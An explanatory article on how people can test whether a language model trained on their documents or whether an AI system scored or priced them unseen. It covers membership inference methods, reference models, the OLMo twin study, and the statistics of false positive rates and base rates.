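# How to Find Out Whether an AI System Used Your Data or Acted on You Unseen

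## What is hidden, and what would count as finding out?

AI systems learn from material that people have made, including books, photographs, forum posts and medical records. Companies then use these systems to make decisions about people and to produce scores, prices, rankings, adverts and messages. The people concerned seldom see either the training data or the outputs. An affected person is someone whose data an AI system used, or whom it scored, priced, ranked, targeted or addressed. This person usually starts with only a suspicion.

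A person may suspect either of two things. The first is that a developer used their data to train a model, which leaves at most a faint trace in the model, mixed with the influence of everything else it learned from. The second is that a finished system acted on them, for example by denying them an interview or charging them a higher price. This need not change the model, and its traces lie in those outcomes and in whatever records the company keeps. The two suspicions therefore need different tests, and probing a model for traces of a book can't substitute for comparing the prices shoppers paid, or the reverse.

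Three cases illustrate the subject. A novelist suspects that a chatbot's developer trained on her books. A job applicant receives a quick rejection and wonders whether software ranked him before any human read his file. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik make a similar allegation in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which accuses Eightfold AI of secretly scoring applicants from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) dates the complaint to January 2026. A grocery shopper wonders whether the app shows her neighbour a lower price for the same eggs. Her question is reasonable, since Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) compared the screens of 437 Instacart shoppers, and Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart afterwards ended its price tests.

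The same data can be used both to act on the applicant and to train a system. A firm may scrape his social media profile and feed it into a finished system that scores him, and may separately use the profile to train the next version. He would need different evidence for each use.

In all three cases, finding out means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The novelist needs to know how the model would behave if it had not been trained on her books. A model trained in the same way but without the data in question is called the counterfactual model. The shopper needs to know what price someone else would have seen at the same moment, and the applicant needs to know how his file would have fared without the score. Nobody can observe these alternatives directly, so the methods differ mainly in which substitutes they use.

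### What training leaves behind

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by repeatedly giving them the beginning of a passage from a huge collection of text and having them predict the next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

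The loss measures how badly the prediction went. For a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word which actually came next. If the passage continues with "all", the loss at that point is 0.82, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53, and a word that the model had rated at one in a thousand would cost 6.9. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens:

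$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Some papers instead report the average log-likelihood, which is the same number with the sign reversed. Others report perplexity, which converts the loss into something like a number of choices. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely words.

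After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. If the novelist's chapter was in the training data, the procedure adjusted the model at least once to predict her sentences better. It never did this for a chapter outside the training data, so we expect a lower loss on members (documents that were in the training data) than on non-members. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. The simplest form classifies a text as a member if the model's loss on it falls below some cut-off.

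A model's loss on text it was trained on can be only slightly lower than its loss on other text. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting that turns memorization up or down. At the lowest setting, the finished model had an average loss of 2.41 on its training text and about 2.56 on other text. In perplexity, that is roughly 11 choices per token against 13. At the highest setting, the average loss on training text dropped to 1.74, or about 6 choices, while the loss on other text hardly changed. But individual texts differ from one another by far more than 0.15 for reasons unrelated to training. A boilerplate legal clause is easier to predict than an experimental poem, whether or not the model was trained on either.

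Training on the same text many times leaves a stronger trace in the model. It is also a common cause of overfitting, which means that the model does much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of large language models often make only one pass through the training data, so the model may have trained on the novelist's chapter just once. But a single pass may include many copies of a popular text, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found signs that repeated exposure helps a model avoid forgetting a sequence.

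It is less clear when the mark forms during training. *Don't Forget!* reports that a large share of memorization happens very early, whereas in *Memory Dial* the gap between seen and unseen text appeared only 40 to 50 per cent of the way through. The results may differ because the first paper looked at sequences that a model can recite and the second looked at average loss.

Copies also make a low loss harder to interpret. A model that never trained on the novel itself could still predict its famous first line easily, because reviewers and fans have quoted it so widely. The novelist therefore needs to judge how inherently predictable her text is, for example by comparing the model's loss with that of a reference model, a second model that did not train on the text.

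### How much an outsider can see

All of this requires measuring the loss, which the affected person often cannot do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible kinds of access roughly as follows.

| Access | What its holder sees | What it offers the novelist | What it offers the applicant or shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Text to compare with her own | Scores or prices for test profiles |
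| Grey-box | Also limited inner information, typically word probabilities | The loss, or part of it | Sometimes the system's confidence in a decision |
| White-box | The weights and inner workings | The exact loss on any text | The calculation behind a score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, details of deployment | A direct search for her book | With logs included, the record of the decision |

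The last row does not follow from the one above it, because a model's weights contain no list of the books it was trained on. Someone with a complete copy of the model would still have to infer what went into it. Audit access means permission to inspect a system's records, training data, model or logs beyond what the public sees. For finding out what a model was trained on, access to the training data is more useful than access to the model.

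The vocabulary varies between fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's weights or training data. Its typical example is a business that runs another company's model. An employer that rents a screening tool could be in that position, and its logs would help a rejected applicant much more than word probabilities would.

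The novelist, though, needs word probabilities, and commercial developers have been withdrawing them. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists what the main paid interfaces return. GPT-4 and Gemini return the 20 most likely next words with their probabilities, Microsoft's Azure service returns five, and GPT-5 and Claude return none. Even a list of 20 gives only part of the loss, because the word the novelist actually wrote may not be on it.

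Newer models return fewer probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove requests for probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which they can do in some smaller models in the family but not in GPT-6 Astra. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer called J_Kvt asked where the probabilities had gone and was told that models in the 3.X series no longer return them.

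When a model returns only text, the novelist can still sample many continuations of her own sentences and count how often the word she wrote next appears. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) likewise uses only generated continuations as evidence. Sampling is slower and noisier than reading a probability directly. Models with published weights are much easier to test, because anyone with suitable hardware can compute the exact loss on her text.

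The applicant and the shopper often have less than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least that much, and notes that an AI system, unlike a human hiring manager, can be asked the same question repeatedly with small changes. This only helps someone who can submit those questions. An applicant submits one file, once, and may see no score, while a shopper sees one price. Each has a single observation of a system that would take thousands of queries to test properly, so evidence about hidden action often requires many people to pool what they saw.

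### How often a test accuses wrongly

Suppose the novelist gets a loss of 2.1 for her chapter. To interpret that number, she needs to know how likely a loss that low would be if the model had never trained on the chapter, so her inquiry is a hypothesis test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the two hypotheses with a thought experiment. The developer collects the training data, including the chapter, and flips a coin to decide whether to remove the chapter before training (the null hypothesis) or leave it in (the alternative). The novelist sees only the finished model. She picks a quantity to measure, such as the loss, fixes a range of values that she will count as evidence of training, and rejects the null hypothesis if the measurement falls in that range.

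The true positive rate (TPR) of such a test is the share of members it correctly identifies, so a TPR of 50 per cent means that it misses half of them. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. Raising the cut-off, so that more losses count as evidence of membership, catches more members but also leads to more false accusations against developers. This trade-off disappears only if the losses of members and non-members do not overlap at all.

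Which error matters more depends on who has to be convinced. If the novelist is only deciding whether to write to a lawyer, she can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues use the term "training data proof" for evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on particular data. In that setting, the developer will ask how often the same test would accuse a company that had not used the data, and the claimant needs to answer with a very small number that can be defended.

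Researchers often sum up a test in one figure, the AUC, which is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the novelist's purpose, the AUC can badly mislead. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) imagine a test whose AUC is barely above 0.5 because it guesses about almost everyone, even though it identifies 0.1 per cent of members with certainty.

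Carlini and colleagues also show the reverse with a real model. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, kept another 25,000 aside, and applied the simple loss test to both sets. The test was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of photographs with the lowest losses, which it rated most likely to have been in the training data. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1 per cent, where the loss test identified none of the training photographs.

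How far to trust a particular accusation depends on the base rate, the share of tested cases in which the suspicion is true, as well as on the FPR. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are members, and a test has a TPR of 50 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. The test flags 5 of the 10 members and about 10 of the 990 non-members. About two-thirds of its accusations are therefore wrong, despite the low FPR.

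Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use the general formula, where $p$ is the base rate and precision is the share of accusations that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

They count an accusation as reliable only if precision is at least 95 per cent. With the figures above, the FPR would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.027 per cent, or one false alarm in some 3,800 non-members. Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 documents are members. The same test then flags 250 members and 5 non-members, so 98 per cent of its accusations are right, but only because members are more common. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticises almost all research on membership inference for reporting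 results on such half-and-half collections, which make the tests look more precise than they would be where members are rare.

It is hard to say whether they are rare in the novelist's case. The base rate is probably well above 1 per cent for a bestseller that has circulated online for years, and it is near zero for a manuscript that never left her desk. The developer knows the answer but she does not, so an honest claimant would show how the conclusion changes across a range of assumed base rates.

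The same reasoning applies to the other two cases. For the shopper, the null hypothesis is that the app treats everyone alike, and the two prices differ because she and her neighbour looked at different times or at different branches. A false positive would be accusing the app of individual pricing when the difference came from a sale that ended at noon. For the applicant, the null hypothesis is that a person read his file and preferred someone else.

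Evidence that an AI system was trained on someone's data can come from statistical tests on single documents or whole collections, marks the owner planted in the data before publishing it, and passages the model reproduces word for word. Evidence that a system acted on a person can come from comparing outcomes across many people and from trying to recognise machine-written messages. Legal rights to an explanation or a copy of one's records, and audits with inside access, can provide evidence of either.

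## Can a test show that a model was trained on one document?

A test usually can't show this if the model trained on the document only once. Researchers can measure the effect of a single pass on average across thousands of documents, but for most individual documents the effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between texts. The odds improve a good deal when the training data held several copies of the document. They also improve when the document was in a small, specialised collection that a company used to fine-tune the model, which means to train it further.

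### Correcting for difficulty

Suppose again that the novelist's chapter has a loss of 2.1. The plain loss test compares that figure with one cut-off for all texts. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, some texts are harder than others before training, and training shifts their losses by different amounts. In their experiment with photographs, the test was better at ruling membership out than at confirming it, since the 1 per cent of photographs with the highest losses were all non-members.

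Most later tests are designed to correct the score for the difficulty of the text. The correction that takes the least computation uses zlib, a file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the compressed length is a rough gauge of how predictable a text is to a program with no training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) divides the total loss over all tokens by the compressed length in bytes. A boilerplate legal clause has a low loss, but it also has a short compressed length, so its ratio may not be unusually low.

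Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model rated least likely. It averages their log-probabilities and ignores the rest:

$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $S$ is the K per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and K is often 20. The method assumes that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities. Suppose two ten-token sentences both have an average loss of 2.2. In the first, every token has a loss of 2.2, while in the second, eight tokens have a loss of 1.0 and two have a loss of 7.0. Min-20% scores the sentences at −2.2 and −7.0, so the second looks much less like a member. A variant called Min-K%++ first rescales each token's score by the average and spread of the log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary at that point.

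A reference model gives a more direct correction. The tester computes the loss on the same text under both models and subtracts:

$$r(x) = \text{loss}_{\text{ref}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

If the reference model's loss on the chapter is 2.15, the reference ratio $r$ is 0.05, and the target model predicts the chapter slightly better than the reference model does. This may be because the target trained on the chapter, because it is a better model, or because it trained on more novels. The closer the reference model is to the counterfactual model, the fewer alternative explanations remain.

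In 2021 Carlini and colleagues turned this comparison into a full statistical test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, which is still among the strongest known. The tester trains many reference models, which the paper calls shadow models, in the same way as the target but on random halves of a pool of data. Any given document therefore lands in about half of them. The tester scores the document under every shadow model, fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that did not, and then checks which curve better fits the target's score $s$:

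$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}},\ \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the shadow models that trained on the chapter have an average loss of 2.10 on it, the others average 2.15, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.03. A target loss of 2.10 then gives a ratio of about 4, which is weak evidence. The ratio depends as much on the spread of the scores as on the gap between the averages, so if the curves were a third as wide, the same gap of 0.05 would give a ratio above 250,000.

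The ratio has a theoretical justification, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any given FPR, no test catches more members than one that applies a cut-off to the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces a whole model to one score and assumes bell curves. (For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the score, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, because raw losses do not follow a bell curve.)

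The paper's comparison of older tests supports its case for judging tests at very low FPRs. One older test made confident guesses only about unusual pictures and was right 53.5 per cent of the time, less often than the plain loss test. Yet at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, it identified 2.2 per cent of members, while the loss test identified none. LiRA, with 256 shadow models, identified 8.4 per cent. On a small language model trained on the same text 20 times, LiRA identified 1.4 per cent.

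Each shadow model for the small photographs took about six minutes to train, but nobody outside a large laboratory can train 256 copies of a commercial chatbot. A claimant therefore needs a method that requires less training. The offline version of LiRA uses only models that did not train on the document and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them. With one such model, and the same spread assumed for every document, its score increases with $r(x)/\sigma$, so it ranks documents exactly as the reference ratio does, as Banaei and colleagues note. For someone with a single reference model, LiRA therefore reduces to the simple subtraction.

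### How the tests do on language models

It was long unclear whether tests did poorly on language models because the tests were weak or because documents leave only a weak trace in the model. To find out, Hayes and colleagues ran the compute-intensive test. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on subsets of a large collection of web text, and used 128 of them to test each target model. They assigned documents to models at random, so members and non-members did not differ systematically.

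When a model made one pass through a typical amount of data for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 hardly changed it. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million weights, while the model with a billion weights had an AUC of 0.553. Training for more passes raised the AUC. For one small model, it was 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

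The verdicts on individual documents were less reliable than these averages suggest. In a pool where half the documents had been used to train one model, LiRA picked out the 1,000 it rated most likely to be training data, and 287 of them were not. For many documents, the verdict was about as likely to be wrong as right, and it could change when the researchers trained on the same data in a different order.

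Those models were small, and several other papers report AUCs of about 0.8 on larger ones. Most of these figures come from benchmarks that sort texts by date. WikiMIA, for example, treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. A model may have a lower loss on the older text because it trained on that text, or because the text concerns people and events that many other documents mention. Researchers call such a difference in topic, date or style between the two groups distribution shift.

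In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and removed as much of the shift from it as they could. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), publishes the training data. For each of nine kinds of text, they took non-members from the same source as the members and discarded any that shared 20 per cent or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. They then chose members with similar vocabulary and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier to guess membership from the words alone. Its AUC stayed within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text.

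Of 18 tests run on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, two reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them was zlib, among the oldest and simplest of the tests. The 15 tests that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58. These figures overstate how well the tests work on ordinary prose. Among the better-performing tests, the AUC was 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written maths exercises and 0.59 on everything else, with academic papers at 0.50. Repetition did not explain the gap, since the web pages in the benchmark had more copies in the training data than any of the maths sets.

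Shi and colleagues then chose the members at random again, matching only the number and length of the texts. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, in unpredictable directions. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss test (in its perplexity form) rose by 0.29, while that of zlib fell by 0.31. A high AUC therefore means little if the source of the non-members is unknown.

### A model and its twin

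Matching can make two groups of texts alike, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without a particular document. Banaei and colleagues found a way to observe that almost directly. AI2 trained OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in its family, on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a second stage called mid-training. It released the model from before mid-training, the mid-training data, and several complete mid-training runs. A number called the seed sets the order of the data in each run.

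The researchers started from the same model and re-ran the whole stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 24,081 of about 12.2 million chunks of text with documents they chose. AI2's released run did not include those documents at that stage, so it serves as the counterfactual model, which the researchers call the twin.

The researchers took the documents mainly from arXiv (an archive of research papers), Wikipedia and StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites). Within each source, they grouped candidates by length, sorted them by how predictable they were to the model before the stage began, and paired neighbours, which gave 7,814 pairs. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. Most of the results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with the chosen document inserted once. To make sure these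 documents were new, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates that had one.

For each document $d$ they computed the gain, which is the reference ratio with the twin as reference:

$$\tau(d) = \text{loss}_{\text{twin}}(d) - \text{loss}_{\text{re-run}}(d)$$

They then subtracted the left-out document's gain from the inserted document's gain in each pair. The average difference was 0.0221 per token, so one exposure raised the probability of a typical token by about 2 per cent. The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs. Because they chose at random which document to insert, this result is very hard to explain by anything other than the training.

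An affected person, however, has one document and no matched document to compare it with. Ranking all the documents by gain gave an AUC of 0.767. With a single cut-off for all documents, the test caught 3.8 per cent of members at an FPR of 1 per cent and 0.19 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect, so the two groups overlap almost everywhere. At the 1 per cent FPR, 79 per cent of accusations would be right if half of the tested documents were members, but only 17 per cent would be right if one in 20 were.

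The researchers also tried a standardised version, which divides a document's ratio by its estimated standard error:

$$z(d) = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average difference per token between the two models, $s_\delta$ is its spread within the document, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of tokens, reduced because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A small but steady difference over thousands of tokens counts for more than an erratic one in a short post. This raised the share of members detected at 1 per cent FPR to 8.8 per cent.

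The table shows how much depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC, plain ratio | Members caught at 1% FPR, plain ratio | Members caught at 1% FPR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| The model published before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| A run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% |

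Without a reference model, the tests were close to guessing. Even zlib, which performed best in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, had an AUC of only 0.517 here. The twin study matched its pairs on predictability, and its main group contained no maths exercises or repeated documents. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such scores mostly measure how surprising a text is. The result in the third row of the table is nearly as good as the one in the fourth, but it requires a second training run on the developer's exact data, which someone suing a commercial developer will not have.

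The test works better with a separate cut-off for each kind of document. About nine-tenths of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, which made the model better at arXiv papers in general. Papers that were left out gained 0.0421 per token, more than the extra 0.0232 that a paper gained from being included. A single cut-off has to be set above the scores of all those left-out papers, so it misses members from other sources. With one cut-off per source, the test caught 16.5 per cent of members at 1 per cent FPR, or 31.4 per cent with standardised scores. The plain ratio caught 52 per cent of the StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 per cent of the arXiv papers. A chapter of a novel is probably more like the papers. Lengthening the excerpt from 16 to 4,096 tokens raised the AUC on papers from 0.587 to 0.726, but adding the rest of the paper made almost no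 difference.

The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test caught 6 per cent of papers inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough, because each group of repeated papers had only about 100 pairs and one or two documents set the cut-off. Still, they suggest that the test is much more likely to detect training on a widely copied bestseller than on an obscure novel.

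The trace also fades. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted near the end kept 82 per cent. The early ones had a higher peak, because the model's weights change in larger steps early in the stage, so the two groups ended up about equally detectable. The study did not repeat the first stage of 4 trillion tokens, so it does not show how much of the trace remains from a book used in that stage.

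The researchers put both models through AI2's full post-training, which turns a model into a chatbot by teaching it to follow instructions and rewarding it for preferred or correct answers. Afterwards, 89 per cent of the average effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, partly because the strongest signal now came from different documents.

Even with a perfect reference model, it is somewhat unclear what counts as "the document". *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches the original. The twin study measured this on a small scale. A model trained on a paper's source file showed only about a third of the effect when researchers tested it on text taken from the PDF. The novelist's manuscript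 file may differ in similar ways from any copy a developer obtained.

### When the interface returns only text

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial interfaces withhold token probabilities. A tester using one of these has to sample the model's output instead. Early methods had the model continue a passage at length and counted how many of the original words it reproduced. But each generated word changes the context for the next, so the continuation soon drifts away from the original. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, therefore sample one word at a time and restore the original text before each new word.

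*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* builds on this. For each word of the passage, the tester submits all the text before it several times and records the first word of each reply. Exact matches are rare in a handful of samples, so a word close in meaning earns partial credit, such as "couch" when the passage has "sofa". The average credit for each word estimates its probability, and the logarithms of these averages give an estimated log-likelihood for the passage.

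The tester then repeats the procedure twice, once with a block of known non-members placed before the passage and once with a block of presumed members. Unrelated non-member text tends to lower the estimated likelihood of members more than that of non-members, so the final score compares the two conditions. With ten samples per word, a 32-word passage takes nearly a thousand queries.

The paper reports an average true positive rate of 42 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, with 22 per cent on the Claude model. The benchmark may not isolate the effect of training on a given article, though the result would be remarkable for text alone if it did. Yi and Li built the benchmark with Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as members of the training data and events from March to September 2025 as non-members. A model may find the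 older events easier because it learned about them from thousands of other pages. The developers have also not confirmed which articles they used, and without texts known to be absent from the training data, nobody can establish the actual false positive rate on these models.

The results also vary between studies. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.867 for their method on Claude-4.5-Haiku, but the later paper's re-run on the same model and benchmark gave 0.605. Both used only about 120 texts of each kind and ten samples per word, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

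Yi and Li also tested open models on a benchmark whose non-members are documents that the developer took from the same sources as the training data but kept out of training. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, their AUC was 0.54 for posts from the Hacker News forum, 0.57 for general web text and 0.91 for maths problems. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with full access to probabilities. For ordinary prose, a text-only test of one document currently gives only weak evidence that a model was trained on it.

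### Methods that report better results

Some newer tests do more than read off a model's scores. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, further train a model with published weights to complete the suspect document. The model generates continuations from the document's opening, and training rewards those that overlap with the true ending or with one of several decoy endings from other documents. They hypothesize that this training brings out text already stored in the weights more easily than it teaches new text, so documents in the original training data should become easier to reconstruct than others.

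The AUC falls as the non-members become more like the members. It was 0.924 on arXiv papers, with later-dated papers as non-members, and 0.784 on books, with non-members from books published after 2023. It was 0.606 on a harder set that pairs versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different dates, though the method still beat Min-K%++, which scored 0.506 on the same texts. For the novelist, 0.606 is probably a better guide than the result on books.

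The test in *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It turns each document into four multiple-choice questions and counts the document as a member if the model gets at least two right. The average AUC across six models was 0.873. The non-members are less of a worry here because the researchers divided each collection in half, fine-tuned the models on one half and used the other as non-members. But the result is for models freshly fine-tuned on a small collection, where detecting a document is much easier than finding one among trillions of tokens.

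The pass mark of two correct answers out of four is also low. With four options per question, a model that guesses blindly passes about 26 per cent of the time. Requiring all four would cut this to 0.4 per cent, but would also miss more documents that were in the training data. A model can also answer questions about a novel's plot after training only on reviews of it.

The strongest single-document results also come from fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, using only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. The test adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probability from the base model to the fine-tuned one, then divides that sum by the sum of the decreases. Training on a text tends to raise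 the probability of the correct tokens even where the model still ranks another token higher.

On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned in three passes over Wikipedia text, this method caught 66.3 per cent of members at 1 per cent FPR and 14 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The members and non-members were separate sets of 10,000 passages from the same collection, so no obvious difference in date or style would inflate the figures. An outsider can also often download the base model to use as the reference. A patient who suspects a hospital supplier of fine-tuning an open model on her records is therefore much better placed than the novelist, if she can get token probabilities from the finished model.

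A test's detection rate still depends heavily on how the supplier fine-tuned the model. When Ilić and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights on a set of news articles, their test detected 82.6 per cent of members at 1 per cent FPR. When they used LoRA, a common method that takes less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights, it detected 1.5 per cent. On Llama-2, a larger model, the figures were 99.0 and 17.6 per cent. The patient will seldom know which method the supplier used, so she could conclude little from a negative result.

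## Why is a false alarm so hard to rule out?

To measure how often a membership inference test would wrongly identify a document as training data, someone has to train the same model again without that document. Nobody outside the company can do this with a commercial chatbot. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that membership inference can't prove that such a model was trained on a particular document, however good the tests become. Claimants instead have to estimate this false positive rate, usually from texts they believe the model did not train on, and a poor choice of texts makes the estimate unreliable.

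### What the rate measures

Write $D_0$ for the developer's training data with the novelist's chapter $x$ removed, $T(f,x)$ for whatever she measures on a model $f$, such as the loss, and $S$ for the range of values that she counts as evidence of training. The FPR is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S \mid H_0\,\right]$$

Here $H_0$ is the null hypothesis that the model trained on $D_0$, so the formula gives the chance that a model trained without the chapter would still produce an incriminating result. The chapter stays fixed while the model varies, because every training run involves chance. Suppose the novelist makes an accusation whenever the loss is 2.1 or lower. To estimate her FPR, she would have to train, say, 1,000 models on $D_0$ and count how many have a loss that low. If ten did, the estimate would be 1 per cent.

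She can't do this because she doesn't know what else is in $D_0$, developers keep their training procedures secret, and even one run would cost far too much. What she can do is keep the one model she has and vary the text:

$$\Pr_{x' \in \mathcal{X}}\left[\,T(f,x') \in S\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of known non-members. If 1 per cent of them have a loss of 2.1 or lower, she reports an FPR of 1 per cent, but this is not the probability that the test would give a false alarm on a model that never trained on her chapter. Zhang and colleagues use an invented case to show how much the two can differ. Suppose that models which never trained on the chapter have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on luck in training, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that raises an alarm whenever the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong about this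 chapter half the time, yet its FPR measured on the other texts would be zero.

This is unlikely to happen with real texts, and a judge might accept an approximation if the comparison texts were similar enough. The comparison is sound if the disputed text was picked at random from the same set as the others, and if the rest of the training data would have been the same whichever text was picked. Random marks planted in advance can meet both conditions, but ordinary comparison texts generally can't.

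### Choosing texts to compare

Texts written after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data, are the easiest non-members to find. They also differ from older texts in ways unrelated to training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured this difference by trying to tell members from non-members without querying any model. Their "blind" guesses beat the best published test on all eight collections they took from earlier evaluations of membership tests.

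One of the eight was WikiMIA, the benchmark that sorts Wikipedia text by date. Das and colleagues wrote a program that found the dates in each passage and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught 52.3 per cent of members, while the best published test caught 43.2 per cent. A classifier that used only which words a passage contained caught 94.7 per cent. Unlike the date rule and most membership tests, the classifier was trained on labelled examples.

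A collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, is closer to the novelist's situation. Its compilers used only books first published between 1850 and 1910 to try to avoid a difference in age. The members were books the library had added before February 2019, and the non-members were added later. But the library had changed its file format in the meantime, so some links ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Using the first 1,000 characters of each file, the blind method caught 55.1 per cent of members at an FPR of 1 per cent, against 18.8 per cent for the best membership test. When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, the blind method still caught 16.6 per cent.

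The membership tests may still have detected training data, but these results show that such collections can't reveal whether a test responds to training or to age and formatting. The novelist would have the same problem if she compared her 2015 novel with novels from this year. A mismatch in subject or style can be just as misleading. In the twin study, Banaei and colleagues left both research papers and question-and-answer posts out of training, then compared sets of 13 papers with the posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

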